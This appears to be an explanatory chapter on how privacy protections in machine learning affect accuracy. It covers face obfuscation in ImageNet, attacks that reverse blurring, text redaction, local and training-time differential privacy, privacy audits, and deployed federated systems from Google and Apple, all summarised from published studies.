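Only three of ImageNet's usual thousand classes are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but people appear in many of the other pictures. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2022) found 562,626 faces across 17% of the images. They then trained 15 kinds of network on the original pictures, on pictures with blurred faces, and on pictures with a grey box over each face. They tested each network on pictures treated the same way as its training set.

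The networks classified 70.0% of the original images correctly on average. Blurring lowered this by 0.7 percentage points and covering by 0.9. No network lost more than 1.2 points. When a classification counted as correct if any of the network's top five classes matched, the average loss was 0.4 points for blurring and 0.7 for covering.

The accuracy loss is small because the hidden part is usually not what the network has to recognise. Blurring the owner's face in a picture of a dog leaves the dog visible, and most pictures contain no face. The loss grows when faces take up more of the picture. Top-5 accuracy fell by an average of 0.3 points for classes with less than 1% of their image area blurred, and by 4.0 points for classes with at least 8% blurred.

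Accuracy fell most for objects that people hold or wear near their faces. Faces cover about 29% of the area of a typical harmonica in these pictures. Blurring the faces lowered five-guess accuracy by 8.9 points for harmonicas, 8.7 for masks and 6.0 for snorkels.

Accuracy also changed in some other classes for no clear reason. It fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 for Siberian huskies, although most of those photographs contain no human face. The two breeds look almost the same, and the networks trained on blurred pictures happened to label more of the dogs as huskies. The difference disappeared when the correct breed only had to be among a network's top five guesses.

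In *Privacy Blur*, a study from Meta, Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with four treatments of faces, which lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.9 points. They also trained a much larger model on 2.1 billion captioned web images and tested it on ImageNet without further training. It scored 64.8% with the original faces and at least 64.4% with every treatment.

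On German traffic signs, the same large model did 3.5 points better after training with blurred faces and 2.6 points worse after training with black boxes over the faces. Faces have little to do with traffic signs, so differences of this size probably come from chance variation between training runs.

### When people are part of the task

The loss is larger when the program has to find people or work out what they are doing. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (2026) summarises several earlier tests. In one, on street scenes, blurring or cropping people made programs much worse at outlining pedestrians but hardly worse at outlining vehicles. Replacing the people with artificial ones avoided most of this loss. In another, hiding faces lowered performance only a little where faces were small, but a lot on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which faces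 are larger and more frequent.

Hiding people in images can also reduce accuracy on objects that often appear with them. A classifier may recognise a tennis racket partly from the person swinging it, so hiding the person removes a clue.

Mahloujifar and colleagues measured how hiding faces affects a program that maps the position of people's bodies in COCO photographs. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 63.5 to 61.7 with blurred faces and to 61.0 with black boxes over the faces. These losses are two to three times as large as those on ImageNet, even though the rest of the body stayed visible.

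### Can an attacker undo it?

A computer may still be able to recognise a face that people can't. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) blurred or pixelated photographs of known people and trained networks to identify the person in each altered image. Pixelating divides an area into squares and gives each square its average colour. The networks identified 57% of new pixelated faces from a set of 530 celebrities, where random guessing would get 0.19%. They also identified 57% of faces blurred with YouTube's tool, from a set of 40 people.

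On the 40-person set, the networks identified the person correctly more than 95% of the time, even when pixelation used the largest squares, which reduce each portrait to about 42 patches of grey. That set was easy because the networks had trained on eight photographs of each person and had to recognise only two more. An attacker also needs a list of candidates with photographs of each, which a social network has but a stranger may not.

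Blurring also leaves most of the original information in the image, because it replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Mahloujifar and colleagues wrote a program that starts with a random image and adjusts it until its blurred version matches the published picture. The result often resembles the original. The attacker has to know the blurring software and its settings, but some organisations publish these with their images.

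The same approach fails on coarse pixelation because a huge number of images have the same block averages, and nothing shows which one is the original.

For ethical reasons, the researchers measured the attacks on digits and licence plates instead of faces. For each treatment, the table shows ImageNet accuracy after faces were treated and how well a program could read photographed house numbers treated the same way. For the last column, the attacker trained a network on treated digits, much as McPherson and colleagues did with faces.

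| Treatment | ImageNet accuracy | Digits read directly | After reversal | By a network trained on treated digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9 | 94.5 | – | – |
| Gaussian blur | 75.0 | 56.8 | 84.2 | 84.0 |
| 4 × 4 blocks with slight noise | 75.3 | 21.1 | 25.9 | 49.2 |
| One block of average colour | 75.4 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| Black box | 75.1 | – | – | – |

A score of 19.6% is about what always guessing the most common digit would achieve, so a single block of colour hides the digit almost completely, and a black box hides it entirely.

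Of the four treatments in this test, blur gave the least protection and the lowest ImageNet accuracy. The accuracy ranking may be due to chance, since Yang and colleagues found that blurring reduced the same kind of network's accuracy slightly less than covering did (0.4 points against 0.6). In both studies, the stronger treatments reduced accuracy by about as much as blur, so developers have little reason to choose blur for accuracy when the task doesn't involve faces.

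But when the classifier needs the private part of an input, hiding that part from an attacker also hides it from the classifier. McPherson and colleagues also pixelated whole CIFAR-10 pictures. A network named the object correctly 70% of the time with 64 coloured squares left per picture, and 50% of the time with 16. They counted this as a success for the attacker. For a developer who pixelated the pictures for privacy and still wanted to classify them, the same 50% would be the remaining accuracy.

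Hiding faces also fails if the software misses some. In the ten ImageNet classes with the most faces, an automatic detector missed 43 faces in 500 pictures, and human checkers reduced this to 19. Even when a face is fully hidden, a numbered football shirt can identify the player.

### Removing names from text

Redaction software searches a document for details that could identify someone, such as names, addresses, dates and record numbers, then deletes them or replaces them with invented ones.

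Redacting text should affect accuracy in the same way as obscuring faces. A patient's name is rarely evidence of pneumonia, so a classifier that reads doctors' notes should lose little accuracy without it. Losses are more likely to come from removing details that both identify a person and bear on the diagnosis. If a note describes a retired shipyard worker with a cough, the occupation helps identify the patient but also suggests exposure to asbestos.

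Dates are a similar case. Suppose a note records an operation on 3 March and a fever on 5 March. Deleting both dates hides that the fever began two days after the operation, which could point to an infection. Moving both dates by the same random number of days hides when the patient was in hospital but keeps the two-day gap.

Redaction errors can also reduce accuracy. Many diseases are named after people, and a program that mistakes "Parkinson" for a surname will delete the diagnosis along with the patients' names. A program that misses a name leaves the patient identifiable, and even a note with no names may still identify the patient if it describes an accident that everyone in a small town remembers.

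### Randomised response

Blurring and redaction come with no formal guarantee, so their protection depends on what attackers can do. Local differential privacy limits every attacker. It uses almost the same inequality as differential privacy in training, but compares two possible inputs from one person instead of two datasets. If *M* is the procedure that adds the noise, then for any two inputs *x* and *x′* and any set *S* of possible messages,

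$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(x') \in S]$$

Whatever message the company receives, then, it can never be sure which input produced it.

The simplest such procedure is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. A person who has to answer yes or no gives the true answer with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

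and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, the person tells the truth 73% of the time.

Protecting several answers is harder than protecting one, because their budgets add up. To keep a total of ε = 1 over ten questions, each answer can use only 0.1, and the person then tells the truth 52.5% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from random answers. The table shows how often each yes-or-no answer is true when a person divides the budget equally.

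| Total ε | 1 feature | 10 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 52.5% | 50.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 69% | 52% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 88% | 55% |

More features do not make up for the extra noise. Suppose every sick patient would truthfully answer yes to all ten questions and every healthy patient would answer no. A classifier given one answer at ε = 1 would be right 73% of the time. If it instead received all ten at ε = 0.1 each and took the majority, it would be right only about 56% of the time. With a fixed budget, it can therefore be better to drop most features and use the whole budget on the best one.

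Surveys can tolerate this noise because they need only totals. If 10,000 people answer one question at ε = 1, a researcher who corrects for the known rate of false answers can estimate the true share of yeses with a typical error of about one percentage point. A classifier diagnosing one patient has only that patient's answers, so it can't average the noise over other people, which makes local DP much harder to use on new inputs than in a survey.

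### Predicting the loss in advance

A developer can measure the loss by adding noise to many inputs and counting the mistakes, but has to start again for every value of ε. Zheng and Hu (2026), in *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, calculate a guaranteed minimum instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Find out how far a person's features can move before the classifier's answer changes. If the developer can't inspect the classifier, about 18,000 random test inputs around the true values are enough to estimate this.
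2. Calculate the probability that the noise in one feature stays within that distance.
3. Multiply these probabilities over all the features that receive noise.

In their example, a classifier receives one number between 0 and 1 and puts everything from 0.2 to 0.8 in class 1. Someone whose true value is 0.5 gets the right answer as long as the noise is no larger than 0.3. With Laplace noise, the standard choice for a guarantee with no δ, the probability of this is

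$$1 - e^{-0.3\varepsilon}$$

This is 45% at ε = 2. To reach 80%, ε has to be about 5.4. (The paper gives 46% and 5.2.)

Other kinds of noise do better at the same ε. A version of randomised response with 100 possible values keeps the number in the safe range about 62% of the time at ε = 2. The piecewise mechanism, which draws most of its values from a band around the true one and never goes below 0 or above 1, does so about 85% of the time. It was usually the best choice in Zheng and Hu's tests, so a developer could recover a good part of the loss just by changing the type of noise.

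Even so, the guarantee weakens quickly as features are added. If each feature had an 85% chance of staying in its safe range, two features would both stay in range 72% of the time, and ten would all stay in range only about 20% of the time. The ten features would also use a total privacy budget of ε = 20.

Adding noise to a feature doesn't reduce accuracy if the feature doesn't affect the prediction. Zheng and Hu trained a logistic regression to predict strokes and added noise to age and body mass index. For one 79-year-old patient, the prediction would have been the same with any body mass index, so only the noise in the age could change it.

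For tables like this one, the calculated minimum was often close to the measured result. It was far too low for a neural network that classified 7-by-7-pixel images of handwritten digits. The minimum did not rise noticeably until ε exceeded 4 per pixel, or 196 for the whole image, but the network tolerated more noise than that. The network can still recognise a digit after a few pixels have left their safe range, whereas the calculation counts every such case as a failure.

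The digit tests also used a weaker guarantee, with a failure probability of 0.1. The procedure sends the true image, with no noise, one time in ten. This raises accuracy, but few patients would accept it for their medical records.

### Adding noise to whole images

A colour photograph has thousands of pixels, each with three colour values that can take 256 levels. Applying randomised response directly to one of these values at ε = 1 would leave it unchanged only about 1% of the time.

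*LDP-Slicing* (Cao, Li and He, 2026) avoids part of this problem by splitting each value into its eight binary digits (bits). The top bit shows whether the value is in the upper or lower half of the range, while the lowest bit changes the value by one level. The method applies randomised response to every bit, but gives more of the privacy budget to the important ones, especially those for brightness. At ε = 20 per pixel, an equal split would leave each bit unchanged 70% of the time. The method's unequal split leaves the top brightness bit unchanged 96% of the time and makes the least important bits almost random. On one set of faces, the unequal split raised accuracy from 89.8% to 96.7%.

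Before adding noise, the method removes the broad shapes and smooth areas that people rely on to recognise a face. Networks can recognise faces from the fine detail that remains, so this step barely reduces accuracy.

The networks were trained on the noisy images, which lets them adapt to the noise. The table gives the accuracy on chest X-rays and on two face tests, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. Random guessing gets 50% on the face tests. The second column is calculated from the paper's formula and applies to the face images.

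| ε per pixel | Top brightness bit kept | Faces (LFW) | Faces (AgeDB-30) | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 52.9 | 51.0 | 76.6 |
| 5.2 | 69% | 89.3 | 68.9 | 90.5 |
| 12 | 87% | 99.3 | 93.7 | 92.0 |
| 20 | 96% | 99.8 | 96.7 | 92.2 |
| 58 | Almost 100% | 99.8 | 97.5 | 93.4 |
| No protection | 100% | 99.8 | 97.9 | – |

At ε = 1, face recognition fails almost completely, while the X-ray classifier scores about 17 points lower than it does at the loosest privacy budget. Lung disease can change large areas of an X-ray, so a network can probably average the noise over many pixels, but telling two faces apart depends on finer detail.

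The budget of ε = 20, at which the loss looks mild, covers only one pixel. The face images have 112 by 112 pixels, and two photographs can differ in all of them, so the budgets add up to ε = 250,880 for a whole face. Even the strictest row of the table comes to 12,544. For a total of ε = 1, the top brightness bit of each pixel would have to match the original 50.0003% of the time.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee for a whole image is loose, but they argue that the noise protects people in practice because it breaks up the patterns that make a face recognisable. In one of their tests, an attacker tried to tell whether a noisy photograph and a clear public one showed the same person, and was right only about 54.5% of the time.

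The paper's accuracy figures cast doubt on this argument. At ε = 20, the face recogniser is right 99.8% of the time when it compares noisy LFW photographs. An attacker who knows the method could add the same kind of noise to the public photograph and use such a recogniser to compare the two. The attack therefore seems to have done poorly because of the method the attacker chose. As with the pixelated CIFAR-10 pictures, noise can't hide a person's identity from a system that still recognises them.

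The same issue affects a comparison with differential privacy in training. Cao and colleagues report that their method beats DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 at every ε up to 12. But their ε limits what the recipient learns about one pixel, while the ε of DP-SGD limits what the finished model reveals about a whole training image. Their CIFAR-10 accuracy was 80.4% at ε = 20 per pixel, which adds up to 20,480 for an image of 1,024 pixels. De and colleagues reached 81.4% with DP-SGD at ε = 8 for the whole image, though their training required access to the original images.

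### Making noisy images smaller

Noisy images also take more storage and bandwidth, because ordinary compression works by finding regularities and random noise has none. *Scalable Differentially Private Data Compression via Diffusion and Stochastic Codes* (Flamich, Güner and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of an image that is pure noise. It contains no information about the original, but a lossless file still needs the full number of bits for every pixel.

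A method presented in July 2026 adds noise to an image and compresses it in one step. The sender and receiver use a shared random seed to generate the same list of noisy candidates, and the sender transmits only the position of a suitable one. Always choosing the best match would reveal too much about the original, so the sender chooses partly at random. A diffusion model, which has learned to turn noise into realistic pictures step by step, keeps the lists short enough to search.

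Experiments on CIFAR-10 compared the method with adding Laplace noise and saving the result as an ordinary PNG file, using budgets of ε = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 per pixel. For the same classification accuracy and privacy guarantee, the method's files were about 3% to 11% the size of the PNG files.

The benefit is in file size, and the noise still lowers accuracy. In the PNG version at ε = 1, the noise has a scale of 765 on colour values that run from 0 to 255. The program then sets any value outside that range to the nearest limit, which leaves about 85% of the values at 0 or 255. At ε = 16 the scale falls to 48, which preserves much more of the picture, but the privacy budgets for all 1,024 pixels then add up to 16,384.

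The diffusion model had also learned from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures without privacy protection. To keep the test fair, the researchers set those pictures aside, trained the classifier on half of the 10,000 test pictures, and checked it on the other half. A hospital that wanted the same benefit for X-rays would again face the problem with public pretraining, since the diffusion model would have to learn from other patients' X-rays.

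## How much protection does a given loss of accuracy buy?

Blurring the faces in ImageNet lowers a classifier's accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points. Training on ImageNet with differential privacy at ε = 8 lowers it by about 1.8 points, if the developer can first pretrain on four billion other pictures. The two methods guard against different leaks, so the smaller loss does not make blurring the better choice, and the table compares the methods without ranking them.

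| Method | Leak it limits | Basis for the limit | Whom people have to trust | What makes it expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP in training | Model leak | Proof | Everyone who handles the records up to the end of training | Few records, rare cases, many classes, no related public model |
| Local DP on training records | Model leak, and leaks of the records themselves | Proof | Only their own device | Many features per person |
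| Local DP on new inputs | Input leak | Proof | Only their own device | Many features, or a task that needs fine detail |
| Withholding or coarsening fields | Input leak, and the model leak for fields left out of training | Tests of what an attacker can infer | Whoever removes the detail, or nobody if the form never asks for it | Decisions that depend on the missing fact, with no substitute for it |
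| Blurring, covering or redacting | Input leak, for the hidden details | Mostly tests | Whoever runs the software | Tasks that need the hidden part |
| Training defences without proofs | Model leak | Tests | The same people as for DP in training | Usually cheap in accuracy, but weak for unusual records |

Even when leakage from the model is the only concern, how much protection a given DP budget provides depends on the attacker we assume, and researchers disagree about this most when ε is large.

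### Are loose privacy budgets worth anything?

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, trained models from scratch on three medical datasets, with privacy budgets from ε = 1 to ε = 10¹². RadImageNet is a large collection of several kinds of scan. HAM10000 has 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, which the researchers grouped by whether the patient needed immediate treatment. MSD Liver is a small set of CT scans on which the model marks the liver and any tumour.

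The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient for the first two datasets, where 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect predictions. For the liver scans, it gives the Dice score, which measures how much the model's marking overlaps with the correct one.

| Task | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 20 (RadImageNet: 32) | ε = 10⁹ (RadImageNet: 10¹²) | Without DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 65.0 | 68.8 | 70.0 | 70.8 | 71.8 |
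| HAM10000 | 15.6 | 37.5 | 42.8 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| MSD Liver, liver | 42.8 | 74.7 | 79.1 | 91.2 | 91.6 |
| MSD Liver, tumour | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 29.7 | 28.4 |

At the largest privacy budgets, the loss of accuracy was one point on RadImageNet and too small to detect on the other two datasets. The formal guarantee at ε = 10⁹ is practically meaningless, because it allows an attacker's odds to increase by a factor with more than 434 million digits. Even so, the noise blocked the reconstruction attack the researchers tried.

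In that attack, a dishonest server running federated training adds a layer to the front of the network that copies the input image into the gradient, and sets the batch size to one so that images do not overlap. The server recovered nearly every image perfectly without DP, but none well enough to count as a success with DP, even at the largest budgets in the table.

A rough calculation shows how so little noise can have this effect. Suppose the gradient is a copy of an image with 150,000 colour values, clipped to length 1. A typical value is then about 0.0026. For the skin photographs at ε = 10⁹, the noise multiplier was 0.02, so the noise in each value is almost eight times as large as a typical value. An attacker who has to recover the image value by value therefore sees mostly noise. But an attacker who already has the image can check for it in all 150,000 values at once, and the match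 stands out from the noise by 50 standard deviations, which makes membership almost certain.

Ziller and colleagues consider the first attacker the relevant one because hospitals guard their images, and someone who already has a patient's scan has little reason to attack a model to recover it. They also think patients fear reconstruction more than membership inference. They call it negligent to train on sensitive data without any DP, but warn that future attacks could be more effective and that their results do not justify arbitrarily large privacy budgets.

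*Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) had already described a better attack on noisy gradients, in which the attacker has a diffusion model that has learned what realistic pictures look like. Such a model can remove much of the noise because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. When the ratio of signal to noise was 5 or less, the reconstructions had nothing to do with the originals. At about 20, they differed in detail but still showed traits such as a person's gender. With a clipping length of 1, the noise for the skin photographs corresponds to a ratio of about 50, so an attacker with a good model of skin images might recover a lot.

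Both groups gave the attacker unusual powers, including control of the network during training. When Ziller and colleagues used a normal batch size of 3,328 on RadImageNet, the server recovered less than 5% of the images even without DP. Large batches already block most of this attack in ordinary training, so the noise adds less protection than the main test suggests.

In *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025), Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez argue that DP loses too much accuracy at small budgets and guarantees nothing meaningful at large ones. At large budgets, somebody has to test the result for leaks, which a formal guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. They agree with Ziller and colleagues that membership matters mainly when it reveals something else, such as a diagnosis. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) quotes a warning from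 Dwork and colleagues that reasoning about what DP means "becomes unsound when ε is large".

People who insist on a small ε want protection against an attacker who may know every other record, may already have the target's record, and may use methods that nobody has invented yet. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) defends this standard because measurements against known attacks can go out of date, while a proof does not. But Cyffers also thinks people attach too much importance to the exact value of ε. To send the true answer 75% of the time, someone reporting their favourite of 3,790 emojis by randomised response needs an ε of about 9.3, which many researchers would call loose. For a yes-or-no question, the same 75% needs only ε = 1.1.

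Better calculations can settle part of the dispute for budgets near ε = 10. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, examined state-level data from the 2020 US census, released with ε = 10.6. Under the standard conversion, the data could raise an attacker's success rate at guessing a hidden trait by more than 99 percentage points. Their own bound is 52 points, which is much lower but still a serious risk. For an illness that affects one person in 10,000, they put the gain at under 0.001 points. That figure offers limited reassurance, because always guessing "healthy" is already right 99.99% of the time.

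Tighter bounds also let a developer add about 20% less noise for the same proved risk. In one test on classifying text, this raised accuracy from 52% to 70%. Tighter bounds cannot provide a useful guarantee at ε = 10⁹, where the limits that Ziller and colleagues calculated for stronger attackers reach 100%. At that setting DP-SGD has no useful proof of protection, so the fair comparison is with other defences that lack one.

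### Why average attack success misleads

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, made that comparison on CIFAR-10. They begin with a deliberately absurd defence, a program that publishes whether one particular person was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. With 50,000 people, a membership attack on this program can beat guessing by at most 0.002 percentage points on average. Adding more people lowers this average further, but the one person it exposes still has no privacy.

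Real models show a milder version of this problem. The researchers used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images, and set the attack to flag no more than 0.1% of non-members. The attack caught 4% of members across all images, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time for the most exposed image. The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land.

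Training thousands of models for every defence would take too much computing. Aerni and colleagues instead planted 500 images chosen to be about as exposed as the worst real ones, and trained 64 models per defence. They tested five defences without proofs, each tuned to keep accuracy at 88% or more. Three of them show different ways in which an average can hide a leak:

- HAMP replaces the model's confidence scores with random ones and keeps only the order of the classes. The standard attack caught 2.1% of members on average. An attack that ignored confidence and checked whether the label stayed correct when the image was flipped or shifted caught almost three times as many.
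- Data-free distillation trains the final model only on artificial images, made with the help of a model that did see the private ones. It looked like one of the safest defences on average, but the attack caught 72% of the planted images.
- SELENA trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, and the final model learns about each image only from models that never saw it. The attack caught 14% of mislabelled planted images, but 53% when a correctly labelled copy could also be in the data. A model trained on the mislabelled image passes on the wrong label when it is asked about the copy.

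DP-SGD leaked less than all five other defences at similar accuracy. With a privacy budget above ε = 3,000, it reached 88% accuracy, and HAMP, the most private of the five, leaked ten times as much as DP-SGD. With a budget above ε = 10⁸, DP-SGD reached 91%, and the other defences with similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much. Data-free distillation and SELENA were slightly more accurate, at 92% to 93%, but leaked far more.

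On CIFAR-10 without pretraining, a developer can get about 81% accuracy with a proven ε of 8, or about 91% with good results in tests against privacy attacks but no useful proven guarantee. An unprotected network gets over 95%. The privacy tests used one set of everyday photographs and the best attacks on a finished model known at the time. A stronger attack could show that DP-SGD leaks more than these results suggest, as happened with HAMP.

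### What can an audit show?

A privacy audit turns attacks into an estimate of ε. The auditor trains many models, half of them with a planted record, and measures how well an attack can tell the two halves apart. If the attack catches a share TPR of the models trained with the record and wrongly flags a share FPR of the others, then

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\left(\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}\right)$$

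If an audit's attack catches 50% of the training records and wrongly flags 5% of other records, ε is at least 2.3, provided δ is negligible and the rates are exact. The privacy proof gives an upper limit on ε and the audit gives a lower one, so the true value lies between them.

In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (August 2026), Modi, Balaji and colleagues audited classifiers with a proved budget of ε = 10. They trained 400 models for each audit and let the attacker see each model only after training had finished. They also tested a filter that, after each pass through the data, drops the records with the largest gradients, up to about a tenth of the training set in total. The table gives the measured ε.

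| Planted image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with filter | MNIST | MNIST with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered to fool the model | 1.14 | 0.07 | 3.03 | 0 |
| Mislabelled | 0.47 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Built to be unlike the rest of the data | 2.93 | 0 | 3.46 | 0 |

All of these values are well below 10, but a better attack could raise them, so they do not show that the true ε is small. Modi and colleagues note that earlier audits came within about 30% of the proved limit. In some of those audits, the attacker controlled a record's gradient directly. Others, including one by Tudor Cebere and colleagues in 2025, came close even though the attacker saw only the final model.

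The filter does not weaken the formal guarantee, because each record's score depends on the other records only through a model trained with DP. In 24 of 25 tests, the filter lowered accuracy by 1.5 points or less. In the other, on shopping records, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 83.1%. A large gradient can also come from a rare but genuine case, so on medical data the filter might remove the patients whose records are most useful for training. Modi and colleagues found only mild harm to minority groups, as long as the groups were large enough or the filter dropped few records.

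Removing exposed records can also expose others. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) removed the 5,000 most exposed images from CIFAR-10 and retrained. Before the removal, the attack caught 1.5% of members at a very low rate of false accusations. They expected this to fall to 0.1%, but it fell only to 0.6%, because some images that had been safe had become unusual. An audit can therefore go out of date when a few other people withdraw their data. Modi and colleagues checked for this effect and found no other record as exposed as the planted ones had been without the filter.

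They broke their own filter by giving the attacker control of gradients. The attacker planted two groups of records whose gradients cancelled each other out. The filter removed one group, which left the other exposed, and the measured ε for the whole group of records rose from 4.4 to 27.3. They could not repeat this with ordinary planted inputs.

Audits can also make statistical errors. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) tests auditing methods in cases where the exact ε is known, and shows that one tempting shortcut does not give a valid lower limit. It recommends claiming differential privacy only for certified results. A low audit score is useful evidence about current attacks, but a hospital should not report it as the model's ε.

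### Patterns that are true of everyone

Differential privacy still lets a classifier learn the general patterns it needs to be accurate, such as that 90% of people who take a certain drug have a certain disease. Anyone who knows this pattern and sees a person's prescription for the drug can infer the disease with 90% confidence, even if that person was never a patient at the hospital that supplied the training data.

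Kulynych and colleagues build this into their measure of risk. They assume the attacker already knows all the other records, and they count only how much the output helps the attacker guess the missing one. The attacker can make the 90% guess from the other records alone, so it does not count as a leak. That is a reasonable way to judge the training method, but it leaves out the harm to a person whose disease someone guesses from the other records.

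Input restriction protects a person only against a recipient who would have learned about the drug from the form. Anyone who learns about it elsewhere can still apply the pattern. The person can't prevent this by withholding their own training record, because the pattern comes from other people's records.

Often the trait that should stay private is the one the classifier predicts. A cloud company that calculates a patient's risk of a disease learns that risk, even if it receives as few facts as possible. The better the classifier works with few facts, the less anyone needs to know about a person to infer the trait.

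### Does combining the two help?

A hospital can leave unnecessary fields off its forms and also train its classifier with differential privacy. In their 2025 survey, Staab and colleagues write that such methods are easy to combine and that each keeps its own strengths and limits.

A model with fewer inputs can need less noise, so the accuracy losses from input restriction and DP do not simply add up. In the formula by Bassily and colleagues for simple models, the extra training loss from DP grows with the square root of the number of weights. If a model has one weight per feature and the hospital reduces 100 features to 25, this extra loss halves. The hospital could instead tighten ε from 1 to 0.5 and keep the extra loss unchanged. Dropping features improves the accuracy of a DP model if they helped it less than the extra noise they required hurt it, but if the features were important, both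 losses remain.

For images, developers can train fewer weights by using better features. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh argued for this in 2021, using fixed image filters with a small trained model on top. Modi and colleagues cite an accuracy of 60% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 for this approach, about three points more than De and colleagues got by training a whole network from scratch. X-ray tests by Mokhtari and colleagues show the advantage more clearly. Their fixed-filter model scored 6.6 AUROC points below a whole network trained from random weights without DP, but 1.3 points above it at ε = 1.

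Fixed filters alone do not restrict the input, because the hospital still receives the whole image. A patient's device could calculate the features and send only those, but features good enough for a diagnosis may also reveal age or sex, as Askari and Golnari found for chest X-rays.

Two other measured combinations come closer to data minimisation. Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that leaves out whole records, which Staab and colleagues count as a form of data minimisation, although someone still has to collect the records first. Cao and colleagues' face-recognition method removes smooth areas from an image before adding local noise, and removing them barely lowered accuracy.

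If the hospital consults its private records to decide which fields to drop, that choice uses up privacy budget, as trial runs do. It can avoid this by basing the choice on medical knowledge or public data.

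## What do deployed systems do, and what does the law ask?

Google trains the language models in its phone keyboard with differential privacy and publishes the privacy budgets. Published budgets for deployed classifiers are harder to find. The table shows four examples from Google and Apple, and only one is a classifier in the ordinary sense.

| System | Kind of model | ε | What the ε covers | Result in use |
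|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google keyboard, over 30 models (2024) | Language models | 0.994 to 13.69 | One phone | Similar to earlier models without DP, or better than older non-neural ones |
| Google keyboard, English (2026) | Language model | About 4.1 | One phone | Typing speed unchanged |
| Android text selection (2023) | Predicts which words a user wants to select | In the hundreds | One user | No accuracy figure |
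| Apple app selection (2025) | Classifier | 2 in a simulation, none given for live training | One user with one example | Slightly better, but trained on newer data |

### Google's keyboard

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, uses small language models to suggest the next word and correct typing. Choosing the next word from a list of 10,000 to 20,000 resembles classification. Google has trained these models by federated learning, in which each phone uses its owner's typing to compute a change to the model. A server combines the changes and adds noise with DP-FTRL, the correlated-noise method described earlier.

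The first of these models to have a formal guarantee was the 2022 model for Spanish in Spain, with ε = 8.9. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) gives the range in the table, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for every model. Each guarantee covers everything one phone contributes, so it is much stronger than a per-image guarantee with the same ε, but someone who types on two phones gets less protection.

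Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, compared new models with the ones they replaced by giving each to some of Gboard's users. In the US, Brazil and India, the older models were neural networks trained without DP. The private models' accuracy there was 0.1% to 0.4% higher, and the share of suggestions that users picked changed by −0.4% to +0.2%. The test does not isolate the accuracy lost to DP, because the old and new models may have differed in more than the noise that DP adds. The private models were first trained on public web text, which saved about 1,000 rounds of training.

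Google also has far more people to learn from than a hospital does. To reach ε = 0.994 for Portuguese in Brazil, it combined model updates from more than 12,000 phones in each round and let each phone take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. Each round used about as many phones as the Vietnamese X-ray dataset has training images. In Portugal, where Google estimates that only about 830,000 phones are suitable, the model's ε was 13.69.

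Google has since changed the system. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which phones encrypt the training data itself and upload it. The servers process it inside trusted execution environments, hardware designed to stop even the operator from reading the data. Only programs listed in a public log can decrypt it, so outsiders can check that those programs add the promised noise. Under the old system, phone owners could not check what the server did.

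The new system also needs less noise, because it has all the data before training starts and can spread each phone's contributions evenly. In one comparison over 5,000 rounds, each phone contributed at most three times instead of eight, and the noise multiplier needed for the same privacy budget fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

In a live test with 3.5 million phones per group, the new English model did not noticeably change typing speed or how often users modified words. Daly and colleagues describe its privacy budget as three times smaller than that of the model then in use. They measure the budget with ρ, a number from a variant of DP, and ρ fell from 0.641 to 0.215. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε fell by a smaller factor, from about 7.5 to about 4.1, because it grows roughly with the square root of ρ.

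In return, people's typing data now leaves their phones, though it is encrypted. Its safety depends on the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted execution environments have known security limitations.

### Classifiers on phones

*Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes an Apple classifier that decides which app should handle a spoken request, such as one to play music. In a simulation with about 788,000 training examples, it chose the right app 85.6% of the time without DP and 85.2% at ε = 2. The ε = 2 result required 10,000 simulated phones per update. With 1,000, accuracy was 83%.

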